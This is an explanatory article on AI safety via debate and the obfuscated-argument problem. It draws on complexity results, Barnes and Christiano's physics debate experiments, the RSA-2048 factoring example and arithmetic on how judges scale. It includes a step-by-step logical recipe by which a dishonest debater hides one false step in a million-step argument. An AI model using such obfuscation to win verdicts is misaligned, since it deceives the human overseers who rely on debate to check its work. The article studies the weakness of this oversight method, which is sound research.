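# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate, and whether smarter judges can overcome them

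## How is debate meant to let a limited judge check a stronger AI?

Debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. The judge is a human, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and checks only a small part of the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly.

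Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, is becoming such a task. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a test of whether the company's model Claude can develop, test and analyse its own alignment ideas. Suppose such a system produces a long report concluding that a new training method is safe. People can read the report, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, expects them to miss things. Much alignment research has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. Optimisation also tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and some AI-produced solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate.

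A second AI could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the human cannot see, and so may the reply to that criticism. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point the judge can settle. In this zero-sum game, two copies of a model each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner.

The verdict serves as a training signal. Over many debates the model learns whatever wins, and in ordinary use it can answer without a debate. Whether it learns honesty depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as an empirical matter that could vary by setting. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser argued competently and raised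 the relevant criticisms. She added that people need not judge every debate, since a model can learn to imitate their verdicts.

### From a claim to a single step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with code review. One AI, the coder, writes a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program), and another, the reviewer, looks for faults in it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing its execution on that input. The reviewer then picks one line of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the coder assumed. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge settles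 the debate by looking up which version is in production, without having to understand the pull request.

Debaters support a claim with smaller claims, called *subclaims*, and each exchange narrows the dispute to a subclaim that the larger claim depends on. Repeatedly splitting claims into subclaims produces an *argument tree*, which ends in *steps*, claims small enough for the judge to check directly. The *width* q is the number of subclaims under each claim and the *depth* d is the number of times claims are split, so the full tree has about q^d steps. A tree with a width of 10 and a depth of 6 has about a million steps. In a debate that follows one branch of this tree, the judge sees ten subclaims at each of six levels, sixty in all, and then rules on one step.

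Often nobody could write out the whole tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach its conclusion by a fairly short computation, even though a version that a human could judge would be too long for the AI to produce.

Checking one branch can be enough to judge an argument with a million steps because an opponent chooses the branch. If a claim is false, then either one of its subclaims is false or the subclaims do not imply it. An honest debater who knows where the fault lies can follow it down level by level to a step that the judge can see is wrong. If the claim is true and the honest debater has argued for it correctly, any branch the dishonest debater picks will end at a step that holds. A strong opponent's failure to find a bad step is therefore evidence that the unchecked steps are sound, but only to the extent that the opponent could have found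 a bad one.

Computer scientists want a set of debate rules to guarantee two things. *Completeness* means that an honest debater with a correct argument for a true claim can win against any opponent. *Soundness* means that false claims lose. Soundness matters more for a report on whether an AI system is safe, because approving a bad report is much worse than rejecting a good one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly propose rules that reject some true claims in order to keep false ones out.

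### What perfect debaters could prove

To find out how much a debate could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Such algorithms are the usual formal model of a reasoner with limited computing power.

If an AI supplies a supporting argument x and H only checks it, the answer is "yes" when

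∃x H(q, x),

that is, when some x exists that H accepts. Problems of this form make up the class NP: those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Now add an opponent. The condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that there is an opening argument x which survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

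Counting prime numbers shows how debate can let a limited judge check a stronger AI. There are eight primes up to 20. Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are nine. The rules require it to split the range and give a count for each half, so it claims five primes from 1 to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater knows there are only four up to 10 and disputes that half. The dishonest debater splits again, claiming three from 1 to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater disputes the second count, and after a few more splits the dishonest debater could end up defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then test one small number. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 candidates, but a hundred halvings are enough to narrow the dispute to a single number.

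Real arguments are less precise than counts. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters won by being vague. Their rules include a sample debate on this same false claim about primes, in which the dishonest debater says there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the statement is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once in each half. If the range excludes 5, the statement is false. A debater who can choose between the readings after hearing the objection is very hard to refute, and with subtler concepts a full clarification may be too long for the judge to read.

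*Cross-examination* lets a debater question copies of the opponent, taken from an earlier point in the debate and unable to communicate with one another, and quote their answers to the judge. A copy that does not know which half of the argument is under attack has to commit to one interpretation of an ambiguous claim. If the copies agree, the honest debater attacks whichever part their interpretation makes false; if they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the idealised setting, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

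The judge also has to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts how many bits the judge needs to read. In the paper's basic construction, one debater writes out an entire computation as a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations called gates, and gives the value of every gate. The other debater points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. (The paper calls this cross-examination too, although nobody questions any copies.) Pointing to one of m gates takes log₂ m bits and each of the three values is one bit, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

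Applying the trick to the judge's own procedure gives the general theorem. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. That figure is a little low, because the bound depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. A circuit with as many gates as the square of the input's length would raise it to about 43, which is still tiny next to a million.

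All of these results depend heavily on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater has to know the true count in each half to choose the right half. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count takes roughly 2^(n/2) operations for numbers of n binary digits. At 400 digits that is about 10^60 operations, far more than any computer could perform. By that method, the honest debater's task is infeasible, even though the judge still only has to do sums and test one number.

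Irving and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their complexity results "analogies only". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also criticises the 2018 framework for relying on an honest debater that can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* keeps the assumption and lists debaters with limited computing power among its open problems. Obfuscated arguments exploit the fact that an honest debater with limited computing power may be sure an argument is wrong but unable to say where.

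### How good the judge has to be

In theory, the judge needs very little ability. Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE result that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which the debaters' capacity is effectively the only limit. They did not claim that humans are above it. Humans might fall short of it because, for example, they tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and an honest debater may have to rely on a premise that the judge rejects.

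Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the two argue until they disagree about only one inference. A judge who doesn't understand the terms might still see whether the last statement follows from the ones before it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

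*AI safety via debate* reports one experiment that hints at how much the judge's strength matters. Two AI players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing single pixels to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the pixels and had to name their answers in advance. A weaker judge, trained on four pixels, improved from 48.2% to 85.2%. The gap between the judges shrank from about 11 points to under 4, so debate made up for most of the weaker judge's disadvantage. This is weak evidence about harder tasks, because a six-pixel argument is too short to contain a flaw that the players themselves cannot find.

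Barnes and colleagues had less success with human debaters and free-form text. Their debates stayed unreliable even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on each. The team responded by changing the rules, which led to cross-examination.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for raising human intelligence by biological means. Its page *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations, to the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, presents such people as a way for humanity to solve alignment itself. A natural extension is to have them check research produced by AI systems, since a person who can reliably tell whether their own solution works ought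 to be better at telling whether a machine's does. In a debate, however, even an enhanced judge would rule on the step that the debaters had led them to, so an honest debater who could not find the flaw could not direct the judge to it.

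## What is an obfuscated argument?

An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate, although both know there must be one. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating physics puzzles could build such arguments for wrong answers. They had found no debate rules that reliably made those arguments lose.

### How the experiments uncovered the problem

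The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019, with people playing every role. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not, which stood in for the gap between a strong AI and its human supervisor. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so their goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

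The first debates were free text, and dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The team responded with structured rounds, in which each debater made a few short claims and could object to the other's. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final round. Debaters could easily reinterpret their short claims, so the team added cross-examination, which ideally meant questioning a copy of the debater from the moment of the disputed statement. Since people can't be copied, one workaround was to question a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

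The team added more rules as debaters found more tricks. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, so the team let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same point, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score each time they chose what the next round would be about. Barnes told Filan that this deduction favours honesty because an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can reach it after a few deductions and win the points back, while a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

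Debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a *scoring rule* under which debaters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. Under a logarithmic rule of the kind they chose, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points relative to the opponent each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

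A further adjustment covers claims that depend on one another. An honest debater may know that at least one of claims A and B is false, but not which one. The adjustment lets that debater give A a probability of 50%, and then give B a probability of 0% assuming A is true.

The penalty for choosing a topic works only if the honest debater knows where to look for the flaw. This problem had already come up in 2019, when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could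 not identify the mistake.

A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because a judge who does not understand the field cannot easily weigh two large arguments against each other. Barnes was playing both sides, so the honest debater knew everything the dishonest debater knew, as would be the case with two copies of one AI model.

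Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out, several years earlier, that the best move in a debate may in theory be too hard for any real debater to compute. Barnes and Christiano's contribution was to observe that dishonest debaters can often create this situation in ordinary language, without a specially chosen mathematical problem.

### How strong the evidence is

*Debate update* explains the rules and includes example arguments, but it does not report how often judges chose the right answer or how often an obfuscated argument beat an honest debater. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the judges ever met the 90% target.

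The team planned more demanding tests. In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to try to break the rules, in a post called *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She intended to start with a small pilot, then perhaps recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December post contains no figures from these tests.

The team screened its judges after online workers had given low-quality judgements. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

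Barnes's team came up with a number of obfuscated arguments, reviewed them, and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. But Barnes told Filan in 2021, "We haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think others should necessarily accept the team's conclusion on that basis. When a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically". According to the same reply, people may be naturally bad at building these arguments, and machine-learning models could be better at it. The experiments may therefore be as likely to understate the problem as to overstate it.

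### What the judge sees

An obfuscated argument is hard to deal with because some honest arguments look just like it. Barnes and Christiano describe both kinds. In the dishonest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The argument has a few flawed steps among so many sound ones that following a handful of branches is unlikely to reveal a flaw. The honest debater doesn't know where the flaws are, and can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

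In the honest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is true, but the argument for it is long and *conjunctive*, meaning that it fails if any step fails. The dishonest debater claims that the argument has enough flaws to make it fail, but admits to not knowing where they are. The argument has too many steps for anyone to refute this claim by checking steps at random.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
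|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| Flawed steps | A few, in unknown places | None |
| The defender's position | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| The critic's position | A flaw somewhere is too likely to trust it | The same |
| Result of checking one step | It almost always holds | It always holds |

The judge sees only the last three rows. If the argument has a million steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. The judge will therefore accept false conclusions if they trust every argument that passes the check, and reject true ones if they distrust every long argument.

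Barnes and Christiano's final condition is that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Otherwise, the honest debater could overcome the difficulty. The claim about the opponent may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know from experience with many similar problems that it is true, but be unable to convey that experience to the judge.

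### The factoring example

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number. It is the product of two very large primes that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

Mathematicians can prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If an odd number p is prime, then dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 cannot be prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. A computer can run this kind of test on a 617-digit number almost instantly, but the result doesn't help anyone find the factors.

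The honest debater reports that a primality test T finds RSA-2048 to be composite and then proves that T can be trusted. The proof has two parts:

1. Lemma L is true.
2. If L is true, then T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and also makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

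If both of these claims were true, RSA-2048 would have no prime factors. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, a factor is about equally likely to be on either side of it.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about X is false, because T has shown that factors exist. To win, the honest debater has to say which, and doing that reliably amounts to factoring RSA-2048. A composite number has at least one factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters need only search up to there. A debater who could always identify the false claim could split that range in two, keep the half that contains a factor, and repeat, reaching one of the two primes after about a thousand splits.

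A debater who cannot factor the number has to guess at every split which part contains a factor. After one wrong guess, the debate is about an interval that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's claims are true from then on.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere but admitting to not knowing where. However far the debaters expand either argument, they end at a step that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That step is always correct in the honest proof, and it is wrong in the dishonest argument only when the debaters happen to find a factor, which is very rare.

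Barnes and Christiano saw no clever way for their rules to distinguish the two cases. The judge would have to check enough steps of the honest argument to rule out a mistake. If that many checks were feasible, an elaborate debate would be unnecessary, because both debaters could write out their arguments in full and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could check them for errors.

They did not think factoring itself would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look different. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and an error in it would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. An honest debater could explain this to the judge, who could then treat the lack of a known error as good evidence for the proof, but the lack of a known factor as no evidence that none exists. The rules could also forbid arguments that depend on searching for factors. In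 less artificial cases the difference is harder to see, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano thought it was possible to construct an obfuscated argument, indistinguishable from an honest one, for every physics question they had been studying. One of their example trees is about a train on a circular track. The puzzle is probably "Switch" from *Thinking Physics*, which 15ongm seems to have posted on a physics forum in *conservation of angular momentum energy question*. In the puzzle, a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a small one. The reader has to say whether its speed is now greater, less or unchanged.

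The speed is unchanged because the track pushes the car sideways, which neither speeds it up nor slows it down. An answer key from UCSB gives option c for "Switch", and option c in the forum post is "unchanged". A teacher had told 15ongm that the push from the track does work on the train, but 15ongm had read elsewhere that energy is conserved and was still confused. The judges in the experiments probably started out similarly confused.

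An argument can be wrong without being obfuscated. For example, it is tempting to argue that the car speeds up when it moves to a tighter circle, because a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. This argument is not obfuscated, because a physicist can say what is wrong with it. The force from the track points towards a different centre after the switch, so the law that explains the skater's faster spin does not apply to the car.

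An obfuscated tree has no single step that the honest debater can identify as wrong. In the tree that Barnes and Christiano describe, the answer "It speeds up" rests on two subquestions. If the answer to both is yes, the car must speed up, and further subquestions support each of those answers. The tree fails if one of its answers is wrong or if one of its claims does not follow from those beneath it. At the early splits, nobody could say which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node. A commenter noticed that in another tree, about a ball on a string, the honest debater had similarly doubted every part equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

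A debater makes an obfuscated argument by supporting each claim with plausible subclaims of uncertain truth, until nobody, including the debater, knows where the error is. The published argument trees are small enough to draw, so a patient expert could check every node. These examples show that debaters cannot tell which branch to follow, but not whether people can write physics arguments too large for anyone to check in full.

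Barnes and Christiano also drew part of an honest tree for "Switch", which had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement they found at the ends of its branches was over a claim to which the honest debater gave a probability of about 100% and the dishonest debater 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such claims.

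The scoring rule requires the judge to be very confident. If one debater says 99.9% and the other says 96%, a judge using a logarithmic rule should favour the higher figure only if their own probability is above about 98.9%. The judges had to get an easy physics problem wrong to qualify, and Barnes and Christiano thought that asking them for 99% confidence was probably unreasonable. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs sixty independent claims to hold and the dishonest debater gives each a 98% probability, the chance that all sixty hold is only about 30%.

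Their partial tree of the honest debater's argument for an iceberg puzzle had more than 20 nodes, even though they followed only one branch to its end. The honest debater would probably have lost on one node, and to repair it would have had to go back and account for gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. Even someone defending the right answer can make a faulty argument, so a judge who finds a bad step cannot be certain that the conclusion is wrong.

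Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but two candidates appeared in both. The first is a mismatch between the argument and the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. Honest arguments often have this mismatch too, because an expert who reached an answer through an intuitive shortcut has to justify the shortcut or lay out the whole argument without it. The second is length and complexity, but the honest arguments were also long and complex.

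An expert may still suspect that the argument is flawed. Barnes told Filan that a convoluted argument about forces would look "a bit fishy" to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge has the same problem in any unfamiliar field, and an honest debater cannot easily prove that an intuition gained from solving hundreds of problems is reliable.

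### How much a debate can still establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if a judge can't rely on debaters to find flaws, the judge can trust an argument only when random checks would reveal a bad argument. Random checks work for arguments short enough that they would find a single flaw. They also work for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the subclaims. For example, an average of a thousand measurements is stable because three bad measurements will hardly change it. To make the average badly wrong, a dishonest debater would usually have to corrupt a large share of the measurements, and a judge who checked a few at random would soon find a corrupted one.

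This is a much smaller range of arguments than the PSPACE and NEXP results had suggested. Researchers never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power those results assume, but they hoped an AI might represent a problem in clever ways and unpack small parts of those representations for the judge, even when the full argument in human terms was exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano came to see this hope as "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust essentially only the conclusions it has enough computing power to verify.

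If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a powerful but untrustworthy wizard who hands King Arthur a written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins to decide what to look at, accepting a small risk of error. MA contains the problems for which this procedure works. It is NP with coin tosses added to the checking, and complexity theorists expect it to be far smaller than PSPACE.

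A reader of the post suggested requiring both debaters to write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could search the other's for contradictions. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it again gives the complexity class MA.

Debate can still be useful within this limit. An AI can search far more steps than a person can read, so debate may let people verify arguments that no unaided human could follow. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is either short enough or stable enough. To supervise an AI that makes such decisions, they thought, researchers would need either to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters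 can reliably find flaws, or to find reasons to trust what the AI has learned from its data without debating each case.

### What experts know but cannot show

Barnes and Christiano thought that the MA limit had caused serious problems in their debates between people. Their explanation is that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports that confidence and whose every step a layperson can understand and check. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning compact, and the same argument is far longer without them. They may also trust a concept because it has worked for them many times, rather than because they could derive it from simpler principles.

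AI models have the same difficulty. During training, a model may pick up a rule of thumb that worked well across an enormous number of examples. Barnes told Filan that, in principle, the model could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well it had worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent would challenge whichever figure was wrong. In practice, neither debater would have these figures, because an efficient model keeps the rule but not the record of where it came from. The honest debater may therefore have the right answer but no way to defend the reason for believing it.

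Barnes and Christiano distinguish two situations in which a model knows an answer and debate still fails. In the first, every argument a human could follow is so long, and so unlike the model's own reasoning, that the model could not find an error in it. In the second, there is a readable argument in which the model would notice any error, but it cannot convince the judge that it would. A more capable judge might help in either situation. A judge who understood the model's concepts could follow a shorter argument, and one with enough experience of similar problems might recognise that a competent critic would have found any error. But however much the judge understood, the honest debater still would not know which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048.

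## How does the difficulty grow with length, and which parts of it can a smarter judge reduce?

Each time a dishonest debater splits the claims of an obfuscated argument into q subclaims each, giving a tree of width q, the number of places where the flaw could be grows by a factor of q. The debater does little extra work, because it only has to write out the subclaims along the branch that the debate follows. With two subclaims under each claim, the debater writes forty subclaims over twenty levels, while the bottom level of the full tree has about a million steps.

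### One false step in a million

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for hiding a single error in such a tree. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two statements:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two statements imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two statements is false. Statement 1 is the false one if A is false, and statement 2 is if A is true.

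To defend statement 1, the debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and says that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both statements are true if A is true, but if A is false, one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The debater defends statement 2 in the same way, using a third uncertain claim. There are now four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Another round makes eight, and the debater can continue for any number of rounds.

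The recipe needs claims that neither debater can settle, such as the dishonest debater's claims about the factors of RSA-2048. A debater who could find out whether A is true would know which half of the tree to follow, and one such answer per level would lead to the error.

In an illustrative tree of this kind, with a width of 2 and a depth of 20, one of the 2^20 steps (about 1.05 million) is false. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. At a minute per step, those checks take about 17 hours, and checking the whole tree would take almost nine years of full-time work. These figures are worked out from the example and don't come from a published study.

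| Depth | Steps | Chance that 1,000 random checks find the false step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.0001% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.0000001% |

Length makes an argument hard to check only when a small fraction of false steps can invalidate it. Suppose an argument of the same size reaches a wrong conclusion only if at least 10% of its steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong, each random check has at least a 10% chance of finding a false step, so 44 checks find one at least 99% of the time, even if the argument has a trillion steps. The example tree is hard to check because it is fully conjunctive, so one false step is enough to invalidate it. For such a tree, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the honest debater and the judge together cannot do much better than checking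 all q^d steps, if checking a step is the only way to learn whether it is true.

The judge does not have to do that checking personally. Li and colleagues note that some debate rules require the judge to make only one check, but the computing time still grows in proportion to q^d. If the honest debater can search the whole tree, it finds the false step and shows it to the judge.

An AI may be able to work through a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. They used twenty disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 moves, one fewer than the number of steps in the example tree, and the models made every move correctly. Each move was simple and nobody was trying to mislead the models, so the result is little evidence about how well AIs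 judge arguments. But it suggests that an argument may have to be much longer than a million steps before its length alone defeats an AI debater. The dishonest debater can make an argument that long with little extra work, since adding twenty levels requires only forty more subclaims and makes the tree a million times larger. The example tree is best read as representing an argument about a thousand times too long for whoever is searching it.

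### Checking faster

A judge who works ten times as fast can check 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 in the same time, which raises the chance of finding the false step from about 0.1% to about 1%. If the dishonest debater then adds four levels, the tree becomes sixteen times larger and the chance falls to 0.06%, below the original 0.1%. A hundredfold speedup offsets between six and seven added levels, and a thousandfold speedup offsets about ten.

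Hiring more judges has the same effect. Ten ordinary people check as many steps as one person working ten times as fast, and a thousand people could check almost the whole example tree in those 17 hours. An organisation that only wanted more steps checked would have little reason to look for smarter judges.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge whose only limit is patience. In their simplest case, the world consists of many separate facts, each debater can reveal N of them, and the judge weighs each one correctly. The honest debater wins if the answer depends on at most N facts, because they can reveal them all. But with just one more relevant fact, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

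One of their examples is a debate about whether every answer on a list of yes-or-no facts is "yes", when each has an even chance of being "yes" or "no". Suppose the list has twenty facts, all "yes", and each debater can reveal ten facts. The honest debater reveals ten from the list, and the dishonest debater reveals irrelevant facts instead. The judge calculates that the other ten have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being "yes", and rejects a true claim. Even a judge with the patience to hear nineteen facts from the list would be only 50% sure. A more patient judge can reliably assess claims that depend on more facts, but will still reject a true claim if the list is long enough.

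### Making fewer mistakes

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 true steps and has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance that the judge accepts them all is 0.004%. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 37%, and lowering it to 0.01% raises it to 90%.

This matters even in a debate where the judge rules on only one step, because the dishonest debater can choose that step. An AI that has seen many of the judge's verdicts may learn which true statements the judge tends to reject. At an error rate of 1%, an honest argument with 1,000 steps contains about ten such statements, and the dishonest debater needs only one. At 0.01%, the argument has a 90% chance of containing none.

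Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how accuracy limits length. If someone gets each step right with probability a, the number of steps they can complete without a mistake, with probability s, is

ln(s) / ln(a).

With 99% accuracy per step, there is an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% the figure is about 690 steps, and with 99.99% about 6,900. Sinha and colleagues stress that a small improvement in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that the achievable length grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the error rate. Moving from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten, so the length grows about tenfold. In a tree that doubles in size with every level, that adds between three and four levels, as many as a tenfold gain in speed would.

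The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake later. Sinha and colleagues had language models look up numbers and keep a running total, and found that the models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. People usually get better at a task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so the formula could be too pessimistic about a human judge, at least until the judge gets tired.

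Length seems to reduce accuracy at locating errors more than accuracy at judging single steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models assess each step in records of AI agents using tools. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy on individual steps was about 4 to 13 percentage points lower, while their accuracy at locating the first error was about 11 to 22 points lower. This is probably because a model must judge every earlier step correctly to locate the first error.

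False alarms also make a thorough search less useful. A judge with a 1% error rate who checked all 1.05 million steps would wrongly reject about 10,500 of them, and the one real error would be lost among those. At a 0.01% error rate, the judge would still have about 105 false alarms to recheck.

Repetition can lower the error rate without a smarter judge. Meyerson and colleagues asked a model for the same move again and again until one answer led the others by k votes. If each vote is right with probability a, and there is one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

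1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^k).

If each vote is 99% accurate and the winning answer needs a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong result at a given step is about 1 in 96 million. A full pass over the example tree would then contain no mistakes about 99% of the time, using just over four votes per step. The error rate falls almost a millionfold for about four times the work. No plausible increase in a judge's intelligence could match that. Meyerson and colleagues present voting as an alternative to more capable models, and report that fairly small models were good enough.

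Sinha and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Combining parallel answers did not give their models the benefit that making them larger did. One difference is that Meyerson and colleagues voted on every move and gave the model only the information it needed for that move, so mistakes had little chance to accumulate.

Voting works only when the voters' mistakes are independent and the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a misleading step fools 60% of judges. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right answer wins only about 16% of the time, so asking more people makes the verdict worse. An enhanced judge could be valuable here, because a judge who sees through the trick can correct an error that adding ordinary judges would not fix. Human judges may share many such errors, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to look for them.

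### Guessing where the error is

Better guesses about which branch contains the error can help much more than faster checking. Suppose a searcher follows one branch down the example tree's 20 splits, choosing the correct half at each split with probability p. The chance of reaching the false step is p^20. If p is 50%, this is about one in a million, the same as checking a single step at random. Raising p to 60% makes success 38 times as likely, but still only about 1 in 27,000. At 90%, the chance is 12%.

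A searcher with time for 1,000 checks can do better by starting with the most likely step, then trying the steps that go against one guess, then those that go against two, and so on.

| Accuracy at each split | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance that the false step is among the 1,000 likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
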